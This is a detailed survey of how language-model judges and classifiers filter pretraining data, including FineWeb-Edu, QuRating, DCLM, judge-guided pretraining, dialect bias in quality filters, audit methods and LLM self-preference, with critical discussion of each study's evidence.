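Penedo and colleagues began with FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens of cleaned web text, and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 of its pages from 0 to 5. The scale was additive. A page got its first point for containing some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contained advertisements, its third for being coherent and introducing ideas from a school curriculum, and its fifth for being outstanding teaching material. The model had to briefly justify its total before giving the score. They limited the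 rubric to school-level teaching to keep the model from favouring highly technical pages, such as research abstracts.

An existing embedding model then turned each page into a list of numbers, and a linear regression learned from 410,000 of the ratings how much weight to give each number. The researchers kept the other 50,000 ratings for testing and treated them as correct. At a threshold of 3, the classifier had an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines the share of accepted pages that Llama 3 had given at least 3 points with the share of pages given at least 3 points that the classifier accepted. The score therefore measures how well the classifier reproduced Llama 3's ratings, not how well Llama 3 applied the rubric.

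Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of H100 GPU time, and 1.3 trillion tokens passed the threshold of 3. Penedo and colleagues then trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb or the filtered corpus, FineWeb-Edu. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. They chose the threshold as the best compromise between performance on tests like these and on others such as HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday text.

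The filtered corpus was also narrower, with proportionally more pages on education, history and politics and fewer on business, entertainment and travel. The model trained on it predicted research papers better, with perplexity falling from 32.3 to 23.4, but predicted Reddit posts worse, with perplexity rising from 23.8 to 29.9. This may be a good trade-off for a model meant to answer exam questions, but a filter for educational text can exclude text that is good in other ways.

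### Yes-or-no answers, comparisons and chosen examples

Four months earlier, Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, had used a model's verdicts directly, without training a classifier on them. Their method, Ask-LLM, asks a model whether a passage contains an informative signal for pretraining. The prompt describes an informative passage as one that is well formatted, contains some usable knowledge of the world and has no harmful content. The passage's score is the probability the model gives to "yes".

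Ask-LLM and a perplexity filter each selected the best-scoring fifth of C4, a web corpus of 184 billion tokens, to train a model with 800 million parameters. On a scale where 0 matches training on the full corpus and 100 matches the next larger model, Ask-LLM reached 33.0, a random fifth −6.5, and the perplexity filter, with a scorer of the same size, −32.7. The perplexity filter tended to select endlessly repeated phrases and questions without answers. It also gave a poor score to a detailed page about an art installation in Manchester, probably because of its unusual word combinations.

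Sachdeva and colleagues found no correlation between verdict scores and perplexity scores, and they argue that verdicts can avoid the perplexity filter's bias towards the scoring model's training text. The lack of correlation is good evidence that verdicts measure something different, but the judge model's standard for what is "informative" still comes from its training.

Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, had GPT-3.5 compare two texts at a time. They had ranked ten documents by writing style themselves, and the model's comparisons matched their ranking better than its marks out of ten did, with rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.61. They then collected verdicts on 250,000 pairs for each of four criteria: writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise a reader needs. They presented each pair in both orders, because judges tend to favour one position. A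 model with 1.3 billion parameters learned to give each text a rating $s$ that reproduced the verdicts:

$$P(B \text{ beats } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_B - s_A)}}$$

A text rated one point higher than another should therefore win about 73% of the time. Wettig and colleagues scaled the ratings to a standard deviation of 1, then drew documents at random with probabilities proportional to $e^{s/\tau}$, where $s$ is the scaled rating, instead of applying a threshold. A larger $\tau$ gives a more varied selection. With $\tau = 2$, a document two standard deviations above the average was about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn first as an average one, so lower-rated documents could still be selected. Taking only the top-rated documents helped on some tests, but always did worse than random selection on at least one.

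Models trained on 30 billion tokens chosen at random from a pool of 260 billion averaged 44.9 on ten tasks. Choosing the same number of tokens by educational value, with $\tau = 2$, raised the average to 46.7, almost the same as training on a random sample 50% larger. Keeping the lowest-perplexity text gave 41.7 and the highest-perplexity text 43.5, but the comparison left out the middle band, which Marion and colleagues had found to work best.

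The correlation between a rating and the text's log-likelihood under Llama 2 depended on the criterion, ranging from 0.50 for writing style to −0.02 for required expertise. Asking about style therefore partly reproduced the likelihood score, and style was the least useful of the four criteria at $\tau = 2$, with an average of 45.0.

A developer can also leave out the rubric and choose examples of good text. *DataComp-LM* (DCLM; Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared many filters under fixed training conditions. For models with 7 billion parameters, MMLU accuracy ranged from 35% to 44% depending on details of the filtering model. The best filter was a simple classifier based on single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It beat Ask-LLM, as Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) point out in *GneissWeb*. Its examples of good text were popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain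 things simply, and OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions and answers written largely by language models.

This last method doesn't use a model's judgment, but it does use a model's writing as part of its standard for good text. Emami Gohari and colleagues went further with their classifier. Of its 200,000 examples of good text, 190,000 were synthetic documents written by the model Mixtral, and the other 10,000 were web pages that a larger Mixtral model had rated highly. All the examples of bad text were web pages with low ratings. Since Mixtral wrote 95% of the good examples and few, if any, of the bad ones, a classifier could separate the two groups quite well just by recognizing Mixtral's writing.

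### What the classifier picks up from its examples

A classifier that learns from chosen examples estimates how likely a page is to belong to the reference set rather than to the ordinary web. If it learned perfectly from equal numbers of both, its score would be

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ and $p_{\text{web}}$ are the probabilities of the page in each collection. Suppose page A has a probability of 0.004 in both, and page B has 0.001 in the reference set and 0.0001 on the web. Page A is four times as typical of the reference set, but it scores 0.5 and page B scores 0.91. The filter therefore rewards a page for being unlike the ordinary web as well as for resembling the good examples.

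Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, used several reference sets to filter a web corpus and trained models with 350 million parameters on smaller and smaller top-scoring fractions of it. Accuracy on school science questions generally rose as the selection became stricter. But beyond some point the models usually became worse at predicting the reference text itself, and for two of the reference sets they ended up worse than a model trained on the unfiltered web. This should not have happened if the filter worked by finding text like the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from removing bad pages. They also found that the selected text matched only the part of each reference set least like the ordinary web, and that this part tended to be closest to the benchmarks.

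Another experiment used the top 20% of the corpus, as ranked by one classifier, as the reference set for a second classifier, and kept the second one's top 1%. A model trained on that 1% scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the 20%. The paper presents this as evidence that filtered text can be better than a large supply of the reference text. But the 1% was also a stricter selection than the 20%, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the second reference set.

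One classifier learned to score shorter texts as higher quality. Its reference set, OpenOrca, consists of instructions with answers by GPT models, and these texts are shorter than typical web pages. Changing the lengths of the OpenOrca examples did not remove the bias, which disappeared only when the researchers also used shorter web pages as the contrasting examples. A classifier trained on a different reference set did not have this bias.

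Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a test of whether a ranking measures quality. A model trained on cleaner text should predict dirtier text better than a model trained on that dirtier text does. This mostly held when they made text dirtier by shuffling the tokens in some documents, but it did not hold for the classifier's ranking. Models trained on some groups of pages with middling scores predicted the top 5% better than a model trained on the top 5% did, perhaps because the middling pages were more varied. These classifiers were trained on reference sets, as DCLM's was, so the results apply to FineWeb-Edu only by analogy.

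### Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested the FineWeb-Edu classifier more directly in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* They had Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, using a prompt to keep the information and change only the presentation. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar classifiers from Nvidia, which were trained on the ratings of other large models.

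| Classifier | Mean score, original → rewritten | Pages newly above the threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 → 1.49 | 6–7% |
| Nvidia, Mixtral ratings | 1.17 → 1.60 | just over 7% |
| Nvidia, Nemotron ratings | 1.18 → 1.59 | 5% |

The newly admitted share is large for such a strict filter, even though the rise was only 0.3 points. FineWeb-Edu kept only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. In a separate test of the FineWeb-Edu classifier on 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, the rewritten versions scored higher on average in every area.

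Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz conclude that the filters respond to style as well as educational value. The experiment supports this, with two reservations. First, a language model wrote all the new versions, so the test can't distinguish a preference for Wikipedia's style from a preference for machine-written prose. Distinguishing them would require pages rewritten by people in Wikipedia's style, or by Qwen in some other style. Second, the FineWeb-Edu rubric explicitly rewards coherence and clear writing. If a rewrite organized a messy page, a higher score was correct under the rubric, even though the facts were the same.

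The researchers also checked whether the problem came from the large model's ratings. Three master's students independently rated each of 100 pages with the original rubric, and their scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B, a big gap on a scale of 0 to 5 with a threshold of 3. The average gap across the web could be much smaller, because the 100 pages came from those whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting. The rater was also a later version of the Llama model that had produced FineWeb-Edu's labels. Even so, the result suggests that some of the classifier's overrating came from the labels it was trained on, and reproducing those labels more accurately would not remove that part.

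### Text that resembles the tests

Developers mostly judge filters by benchmark scores, which is a problem if a filter favours pages that look like benchmark questions, because some of those pages may contain copies of the actual questions and answers. In *GAPERON*, a report on a family of French and English models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) tested this by hiding 35 benchmark questions, with their solutions, among 99,965 ordinary web pages. Fifteen questions came from MMLU, ten from GSM8K (school mathematics) and ten from GPQA (graduate-level science). The researchers then ranked all 100,000 documents with four classifiers.

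DCLM's classifier put every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's also ranked the questions high, though less consistently. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of pages by the DCLM score, any leaked MMLU or GSM8K questions survive while 95% of the corpus is removed, so they become about 20 times as common in the training data. Godey and colleagues link the high rankings to the classifiers' training, since solved questions resemble both the instructions in DCLM's reference set and the teaching material in FineWeb-Edu's rubric.

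With only 35 questions, the test shows a tendency but doesn't measure how much leaked text real corpora contain. Godey and colleagues therefore searched the training data of OLMo 2, an open model whose developers had used DCLM's filtered corpus. They found exact matches for 24% of MMLU's questions, compared with 1% in its predecessor's data. Some matches were false alarms, such as questions with very general wording, and the two training sets also differed in other ways. Nearly all the models they tested did better on the matched questions than on the rest. Many models might have trained on leaked copies, or those questions might just have been easier.

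The Gaperon developers' own classifier did not rank the hidden questions higher. It had learned from Llama 3.1 70B's ratings of accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness, and these criteria did not mention education. The finished Gaperon models scored below most others of their size on benchmarks, but an LLM judge tended to prefer their continuations of ordinary text. This could mean that benchmark scores overstate the quality of models trained on data chosen by benchmark-oriented filters. The evidence is weak because the developers list several other possible causes of the low scores, including how they mixed their data. In an earlier trial, small models trained on the top tenth of pages ranked by the classifier did about as well on benchmarks as those trained on FineWeb-Edu.

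The gains on MMLU and ARC are real. But the FineWeb-Edu rubric favors school-level teaching material and the tests consist largely of exam questions, so the scores don't measure how the filter affects a model's other uses.

### A finished model that judges during pretraining

A filter can only accept or reject existing text. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called Self-Improving Pretraining that gives the judge a larger role. A finished model, ideally from the previous round, helps train the next one by judging possible continuations of each document and sometimes rewriting the text.

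The training program takes a passage from a document and sets aside the next 128 tokens. The model in training writes up to 16 continuations. The candidates can also include the original continuation and a rewrite by the finished model. The judge scores the candidates, and in the main experiments the program then trains the model to make the best one more probable relative to the worst. Early in training, the original or rewritten text usually scores highest because the model still writes badly. The model's own continuations score highest more often as it improves.

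The judge worked differently for each goal. For quality, it compared two continuations and chose the more coherent one, also considering accuracy and general quality. For safety, it judged each continuation on its own as safe or unsafe. For factuality, it checked for false statements, using the original human continuation as a reference, and gave a label worth 1, 0.5 or 0 points. The safety and factuality scores were combined with the quality score so that a model could not score well by writing safe or accurate but incoherent text.

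Tan and colleagues continued pretraining a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters. The quality figures are win rates against the starting model's text, so 50 means no change.

| Goal | Judge in training | Judge in evaluation | Main result, before → after | Standard benchmarks, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-120B | 50.0 → 86.3 | 47.6 → 50.8 |
| Factuality | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-120B, plus multiple-choice tests | 42.3 → 57.6 | 47.6 → 50.5 |
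| Safety | Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS-120B | 76.9 → 91.1 | 47.6 → 49.1 |

For quality and factuality, the model that had supplied the rewards also did most of the evaluation, and for quality it used the same prompt. A high win rate would therefore be likely even if the new model had only learned to produce text that judge rates highly. The safety result is more independent, because a different model did the judging in training.

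Scores on the standard benchmarks, which have fixed answers and need no judge, rose by 1.5 to 3.2 points, whereas ordinary continued pretraining changed them by less than one point. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, the model trained for factuality improved from 22.4 to 27.7 on one version and from 35.9 to 42.5 on another. These gains show that training with the judge taught the model something beyond the judge's preferences, but they are much smaller than the gain in win rate.

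When the fine-tuned Llama judge replaced GPT-OSS-120B in quality training, the win rate as judged by GPT-OSS-120B fell from 84.3 to 72.1, and the benchmark average fell from 51.1 to 49.6. The lower benchmark average suggests that GPT-OSS-120B provided the better training signal. But some of the 12-point difference in win rate could arise because GPT-OSS-120B supplied both the training signal and the evaluation. An evaluation by people or a third model would help to separate these two effects.

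Rewriting contributed less to these results than the method's description suggests. The quality and factuality experiments did not use it, and the best safety model learned from its own continuations and the original text. Rewriting mattered more when Tan and colleagues trained a model from scratch. Training on safe rewrites alone raised the safety score from 85.2 to 96.7, and adding the judge raised it to 97.5. The judge mainly improved quality there, raising the win rate against the original Llama model from 1.6 with rewrites alone to 32.4.

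The experiments cover only one step of the proposed cycle. The judges were larger and newer than the models they helped to train, and none of the trained models then judged training text for a successor.

### How far does the rubric control the verdict?

The strongest argument for verdicts is that developers can state what kind of text they want. Penedo and colleagues could steer Llama 3 away from technical abstracts by changing a few lines of the prompt, and Wettig and colleagues could select for expertise almost independently of likelihood. With a perplexity filter, a developer would have to find a different scorer or choose a different band and hope it contained the right pages.

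A model may not follow its prompt as intended. Wettig and colleagues asked about educational value, but some of the top-rated pages were merely about schools and universities. They also told GPT-3.5 to ignore the language of a text, yet the resulting ratings still favoured English. Before fine-tuning, Tan and colleagues' Llama judge tended to prefer continuations that seemed complete over ones that fitted the context, although its prompt told it to ignore incompleteness. Fine-tuning reduced this problem, but the training examples came from another language model, which had been used to make good continuations worse.

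A verdict also covers only what the judge is asked to assess. When Tan and colleagues trained a model on single continuations of its own, without any judge, it came to produce meaningless strings of words or symbols. It scored 99.5 for safety, but its win rate for quality was 2.0.

Verdicts are hard to check against human opinion. Wettig and colleagues chose texts with clear differences, and GPT-3.5 agreed with them on more than 97% of comparisons for three of their criteria and on 92% for facts and trivia. Filters also have to decide about pages near the threshold, where the differences are small. People may also not be good judges of what helps a model learn. Li and colleagues found that human quality judgments had only limited value for identifying good training data. A developer therefore has to decide whether a verdict should match a careful reader's opinion or predict benchmark scores,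 because a filter can do one without the other.

If the goal is to match a careful reader's judgments, rewording the rubric won't fix every error. For example, a model with little training on a dialect may mistake its grammar for bad writing. A developer can add a line to the rubric saying that the dialect is acceptable, but the model still has to recognize the dialect and distinguish clear writing in it from muddled writing.

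## Whose writing do these filters remove, and would anyone notice?

Quality filters tend to give lower scores to writing that differs from Wikipedia, books and the news. In one test, a rebuilt version of GPT-3's filter scored student newspapers from rural, poorer and less educated parts of the United States below those from richer cities. In another, 13 of 16 filters scored web pages in African American English below pages in the English associated with White Americans. Some of the text that filters discard is spam. The differences in average score are often small, but even a small difference can halve a group's share of the training data, and the benchmarks developers usually run are unlikely to show this loss.

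### School newspapers and GPT-3's filter

For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality classifier from OpenAI's description, with Wikipedia, books and popular web pages as its examples of good text. They ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, then used each school's location to compare its paper's average score with local census data.

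The score is the classifier's estimate, from 0 to 100%, of the probability that an article is of high quality. With other factors held equal, a school in an entirely rural county scored 6.9 points lower than one in an entirely urban county. The score rose by about 0.6 points for every additional 10% of local adults with a degree, 1 point for each doubling of home values, and 0.6 points for each doubling of student numbers. Together, these effects would put a school of 250 students in a rural county where 15% of adults have a degree and a typical home costs $100,000 about 14 points below a school of 2,000 in a city where 60% of adults have a degree and a typical home costs $800,000.

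Even so, all the traits in the regression together explained only 14% of the variation in schools' average scores. An article's subject had a larger effect. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length raised the score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. The comparison between schools did not control for subject or length, so some of the gap between rural and urban schools may come from what their students write about.

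A gap of this kind might be acceptable if the scores tracked quality. Gururangan and colleagues compared the scores with three outside measures of quality. News outlets that fact-checkers considered unreliable scored about as high as reliable ones. For 12,100 essays from an English test for foreign learners, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on which question the essay answered. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than Pulitzer-winning fiction and non-fiction, and lower even than amateur fan fiction. OpenAI built the filter to separate readable text from junk, and nearly all of these texts are readable. The results therefore show that the score is a poor guide to quality within readable text, but they don't test how well it removes junk.

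### Sixteen filters on African American English

African American English, which many African Americans speak, has its own grammatical rules. "He be driving", for example, means that he drives regularly. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) took web pages that a detection program had labelled as African American English and an equal number in White Mainstream English, the variety associated with White Americans and common on Wikipedia. They scored both sets with 16 filters, including a perplexity filter, a toxicity classifier, several classifiers built on reference sets, and three filters that rely on a large model's judgments (FineWeb-Edu, Ask-LLM and QuRating).

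Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the African American English pages lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, so a formal reference set does not always lead to lower scores for dialect. Deas and colleagues compared the averages of each filter's standardized scores, which show the direction of the difference but not how many pages each filter would discard at its usual threshold.

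There are two other reasons for caution. The White Mainstream English pages were about 50% longer on average, and some filters give higher scores to longer texts. The detection program, trained on tweets, also made many mistakes. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers check some of its labels in the web corpus C4. The speakers found features of African American English in 45% of the pages the program had given a probability of 50–60%, but in only 23% of those above 90%. Many of the pages without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The comparison of filters used pages above 80%, so it probably partly measured how the filters treat such lists, which a good filter should remove.

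Deas and colleagues also scored African American English from known sources: transcribed conversations, hip-hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. The filters therefore rate everyday speech comparatively well, but transcripts of it are rare on the web. The experiment included no matching texts in White Mainstream English, so it can't show whether the filters treat the two varieties equally when the source is the same.

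The researchers also measured the share of documents in finished corpora that the program labelled as African American English. It was 0.18% in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2, 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. FineWeb-Edu is selected from FineWeb, so the last two figures suggest that FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept these pages at roughly 3% of the rate for an average page. This estimate is rough because the FineWeb figure comes from a sample and the program's errors affect both figures. A filter for teaching material would also reject song lyrics and search terms in any variety of English.

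### Why a rare dialect has a high perplexity

The varieties of English in a model's training data directly affect its likelihood scores. In 2021, DeepMind measured the perplexity of Gopher language models of several sizes on two sets of tweets, one in language typical of African American users and one in language typical of White users. Perplexity was higher on the African American set at every model size. Larger models predicted both sets better, but improved by about the same amount on each, so the gap did not close.

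In an invented example, a small model has a perplexity of 60 on the dialect and 40 on the other variety, and a larger model halves both. The larger model predicts the dialect better, but a filter that keeps the most predictable half of a corpus would still rank the two varieties in the same order. Adding parameters helps a model learn from its training text but doesn't increase the dialect's small share of that text.

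Some of the gap could still come from a difference in entropy, the part of perplexity that no training can remove. The two sets of tweets may differ in subject, spelling and abbreviations as well as in dialect. A cleaner comparison would use pairs of texts with the same meaning.

Newer studies have found related gaps in what models write. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) counted grammatical features in text from people and from three models. In one comparison, people used "be" for habitual actions about 30 times per 10,000 sentences, compared with 14 for Llama, 11 for GPT-4o and 5 for Gemma. But Llama and Gemma used "ain't" more often than people did.

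Other kinds of score can favour dialect. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) examined ten reward models, which score a model's answers during later training. These mostly gave higher scores to tokens that appeared only in dialect texts than to tokens that appeared only in standard American English. Scoring single tokens is different from judging a whole page, but the result is a reason to test each scorer separately.

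### What a list of banned words removes

The best-known removal rates come from a filter that uses no model. When Google's developers built C4, they discarded every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares C4 with a version built without this filter.

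The last column of the table gives the retention ratio, which is the share of a group's documents that a filter keeps divided by the share it keeps from a comparison group, here White-aligned English.

| Variety of English | Removed | Kept | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 93.8% | 1.00 |
| Other | 7.2% | 92.8% | 0.99 |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 68% | 0.72 |
| African American | 42% | 58% | 0.62 |

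Dodge and colleagues identified the varieties with a program trained on tweets, the same kind that Deas and colleagues later found unreliable on web pages. Deas and colleagues also counted such pages in the two versions of C4, and their totals imply a loss of 37%. This is close to the earlier figure but depends on the same program.

A newer audit shows why results for word lists don't carry over to classifiers. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared the C4 list, a list of slurs and two toxicity classifiers on sentences from Common Crawl. The comparison covered only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so the rates are much higher than they would be on the web as a whole. The C4 list flagged 77% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. For women and men, the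 figures were 61% and 47%. The list flagged 99% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, while the two classifiers flagged 8% and 0.4% of them.

### English standards applied to other languages

Most quality classifiers were built for English, and developers now want to use them for other languages. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) translated samples of web text from 100 languages into English and scored the translations with existing English classifiers. They trained a small network to predict these scores from the original text, then used it to filter a corpus. They kept the top 10% of pages in each language, so each language kept its share of the corpus, but the filter could still remove local content within a language.

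To test for this, the researchers compared their adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier with an existing filter trained on good examples in each language. They used each to select training text for an 8-billion-parameter model, then tested the model's knowledge of different cultures with CulturalBench. The average score was 61.6% with the adapted classifier, 61.4% with the existing filter, and 59.3% when the adapted classifier was trained only on English pages. On INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge, smaller models in four languages showed almost no difference.

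Sabolčec and colleagues conclude that adapting a classifier adds no regional or cultural bias, provided that the English classifier and the network's other components have none, which is a lot to assume. They compared two quality filters with each other, so their comparison would not reveal a bias that both share.

Another of their experiments included a model trained on text that no quality classifier had selected. With 1 billion parameters, the model scored 38.8% on ARC, which tests school science, and 28.2% on INCLUDE, which tests regional knowledge. When the adapted classifier selected the text, the scores were 49.0% and 29.1%. Filtering therefore helped far more with school science than with regional knowledge, but it did not lower either score. With 8 billion parameters, filtering raised the INCLUDE score only from 38.0% to 38.2%.

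### How to audit the discarded text

Gains like the one on ARC are the main argument for filtering. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that German-language models trained repeatedly on small, strictly filtered corpora did better than models trained once on larger, less filtered ones. Much of the web is boilerplate, advertising and machine-made lists. Nait Saada and colleagues attributed most of the benefit of reference-set filters to removing bad pages. A group may therefore have a low retention ratio because the filter misjudges its writing or because more of its pages are spam, and an audit is the only way to find out which.

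Suppose a group supplies 10% of a pool of one million documents. The filter keeps 15% of the group's documents and 30% of the rest, so the retention ratio is 0.5. The filtered corpus then contains 15,000 documents from the group and 270,000 others, so the group's share is about 5.3%, as in the earlier dialect example. In general, if $s$ is the group's share before filtering and $r$ the retention ratio, the share afterwards is

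$$s' = \frac{s\,r}{s\,r + (1 - s)}$$

A small difference in scores is enough to produce this result. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, the filter would keep the group's documents half as often if its average were only half a standard deviation lower. Group membership would then explain just over 2% of the variation in scores. So although the 14% in the school newspaper study is good evidence that other things matter more to an article's score, the filter could still have a substantial effect on whose writing remains in the corpus.

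The discarded documents can look like an ordinary sample of the pool even when the filter removes one group's writing more often. In the example, 85,000 of the 715,000 discarded documents (11.9%) come from the group, which makes up 10% of the pool. Auditors therefore need to compare the rates at which the filter kept each group's documents, and then have people read samples of both the kept and the discarded text.

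Suppose the readers find that 25% of the group's documents are good, compared with 50% of the rest. The filter could have kept 60% of the good documents in each group and discarded everything else, which would produce the rates of 15% and 30%. The retention ratio among good documents would then be 1, and the filter would have treated the two groups alike. Suppose instead that half the documents in each group are good and the filter keeps only good ones. It has then kept 30% of the group's good documents and 60% of the other good documents, a ratio of 0.5, so it has misjudged the group's writing.

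A simple random sample would contain too few documents from small groups. Deas and colleagues estimated that African American English makes up 0.18% of RedPajama-v2, so 10,000 random documents would include about 18 labelled as that dialect. Auditors should draw a fixed number of documents from each group and each kind of source, some just below the filter's threshold and some far below it. The people who read them should know the language variety well and should not see the filter's scores. Native speakers who worked with Deas and colleagues judged that 51% of the texts with features of African American English in the filtered version of C4 were probably not written by a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-written, and others were corporate advertising that imitated the dialect. Keeping more of this text would raise the dialect's share of the data without representing the people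 who speak it.

Auditors also need to know which group a document belongs to. The dialect program's errors make it unreliable for this, and a large language model may not be much better. *DialectLLM* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 identified only 33% of Canadian English conversations as Canadian and labelled 31% American. *AboutMe* (2024) instead uses website owners' descriptions of themselves to document what English filters remove. This avoids guessing from dialect, but it works only for sites whose owners describe themselves.

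Dodge and colleagues provide a partial model for such an audit. They took 100,000 documents that the C4 word list had removed and grouped them by vocabulary. Only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. They also read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned the words "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The list therefore removed a lot of harmless text, although most documents in that small sample were the kind it was meant to catch.

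Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and say which they would remove. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged. That figure probably overstates the usual error rate, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The students disagreed with each other on 15% of their decisions.

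### When the tests share the filter's standard

Developers rarely audit in this way. They usually train a model on the filtered text and run standard benchmarks. Deas and colleagues expect these benchmarks to contain very little African American English because they come from sources such as academic exams and video captions. If 1% of a test's questions were in a dialect and a model's accuracy on them fell from 60% to 40%, its overall score would fall by only 0.2 percentage points, and a small gain on the other questions would hide the loss. A perplexity test on held-out text has the same weakness if that text has been through the same filter.

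The problem is worse when one tool both selects the training text and grades the model. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, has given short texts a toxicity score between 0 and 1 since 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on the service, which is due to close at the end of 2026. Of 223 papers that used it, 29 used it to filter training text and 61 to evaluate language models. Earlier research found that it too often gave high toxicity scores to African American English and to harmless statements about being gay.

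Suppose a developer removes every page that the service scores as toxic, including many harmless pages in a dialect. The next model is trained on less of the dialect and writes less of it. When the developer checks the model's output with the same service, the scores improve, partly because the model is less toxic and partly because it avoids the dialect. A model that wrote politely in the dialect would get a worse score. The test doesn't show that part of the improvement comes from the same error that removed the harmless pages.

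Researchers also used the service's scores as labels to train new toxicity classifiers, then tested those classifiers against its scores or against benchmarks it had labelled, so a classifier that copied the service's errors was counted as correct. The scores also changed between versions of the service. When other researchers rescored the prompts of one widely used benchmark with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

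Hartmann and colleagues call this amplification, but they did not measure whether an error grew from one model to the next. They surveyed how people used the service and its known errors. This evidence supports the narrower conclusion that such an error can persist without the usual tests detecting it.

Tests that don't depend on the filter can detect a gap. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) put questions to several models in both standard American English and African American English, and the models answered the standard versions more accurately. But African American English was already rare on the web before any filtering, so filtering alone can't explain such a gap. To measure the filter's contribution, researchers would need to train one model with filtering and one without, as with Llama 2's filter, and ask both the same questions in each variety.

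## Do models prefer text that resembles their own, and is low perplexity the reason?

Language models acting as judges often rate a text higher if they, or a related model, wrote it. Some early measurements of this effect were too high, because part of the apparent favouritism came from good answers or poor judging. Low perplexity seems to explain some of the remaining preference. In a 2026 experiment with four model families, controlling for likelihood cut the estimated preference by 61%. A filter with such a preference would let more machine-written text and less human writing into the training data.

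### Separating preference from quality

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than its quality warrants. It is hard to measure, since a strong model may choose its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the judge with a "gold" judgement, the majority verdict of three other strong models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). Its DBG score (the difference between the biased and the gold judge) is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge chooses its own answer, minus the percentage in which the gold judges choose that model's answer.

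In one test, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered the same prompts, and each then judged the pairs of answers. The DBG score is the percentage of the time a model chose its own answer minus the percentage of the time the gold judges chose that model's answer. Qwen chose its own answer 52.3% of the time and the gold judges chose it 54.5% of the time, so Qwen's score is −2.2 points. Llama chose its own answer 50% of the time and the gold judges chose it 45.5% of the time, so Llama's score is +4.5 points. Without the gold judges' choices for comparison, Qwen would have seemed to slightly prefer its own answers and Llama would have seemed fair.

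The score also depends on how evenly matched the two models are. Chen and colleagues treat a judge's choice as a matter of the quality gap $\delta$ between the answers plus a bias $b$ towards its own:

$$\text{DBG} = \sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

averaged over all prompts. A bias of 0.5 raises a model's win rate from 50% to 62% if the answers are equally good, but only from 95% to 97% if its own answer is much better ($\delta = 3$). A low DBG score is therefore weak evidence of fairness for a model that nearly always wins.

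A high score can also come from poor judging rather than self-preference. When judging its own answers against Llama-3.1-70B's, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models show less self-preference, but the smaller model may just be a worse judge. If the gold judges chose its answers only 5% of the time, a judge that chose at random would pick them 50% of the time and score 45 points without favouring either model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by other researchers that almost 90% of measured self-preference comes from judges' difficulty in assessing quality. The gold judges are also fallible, and agreed with people on 74 of the 100 comparisons that both judged.

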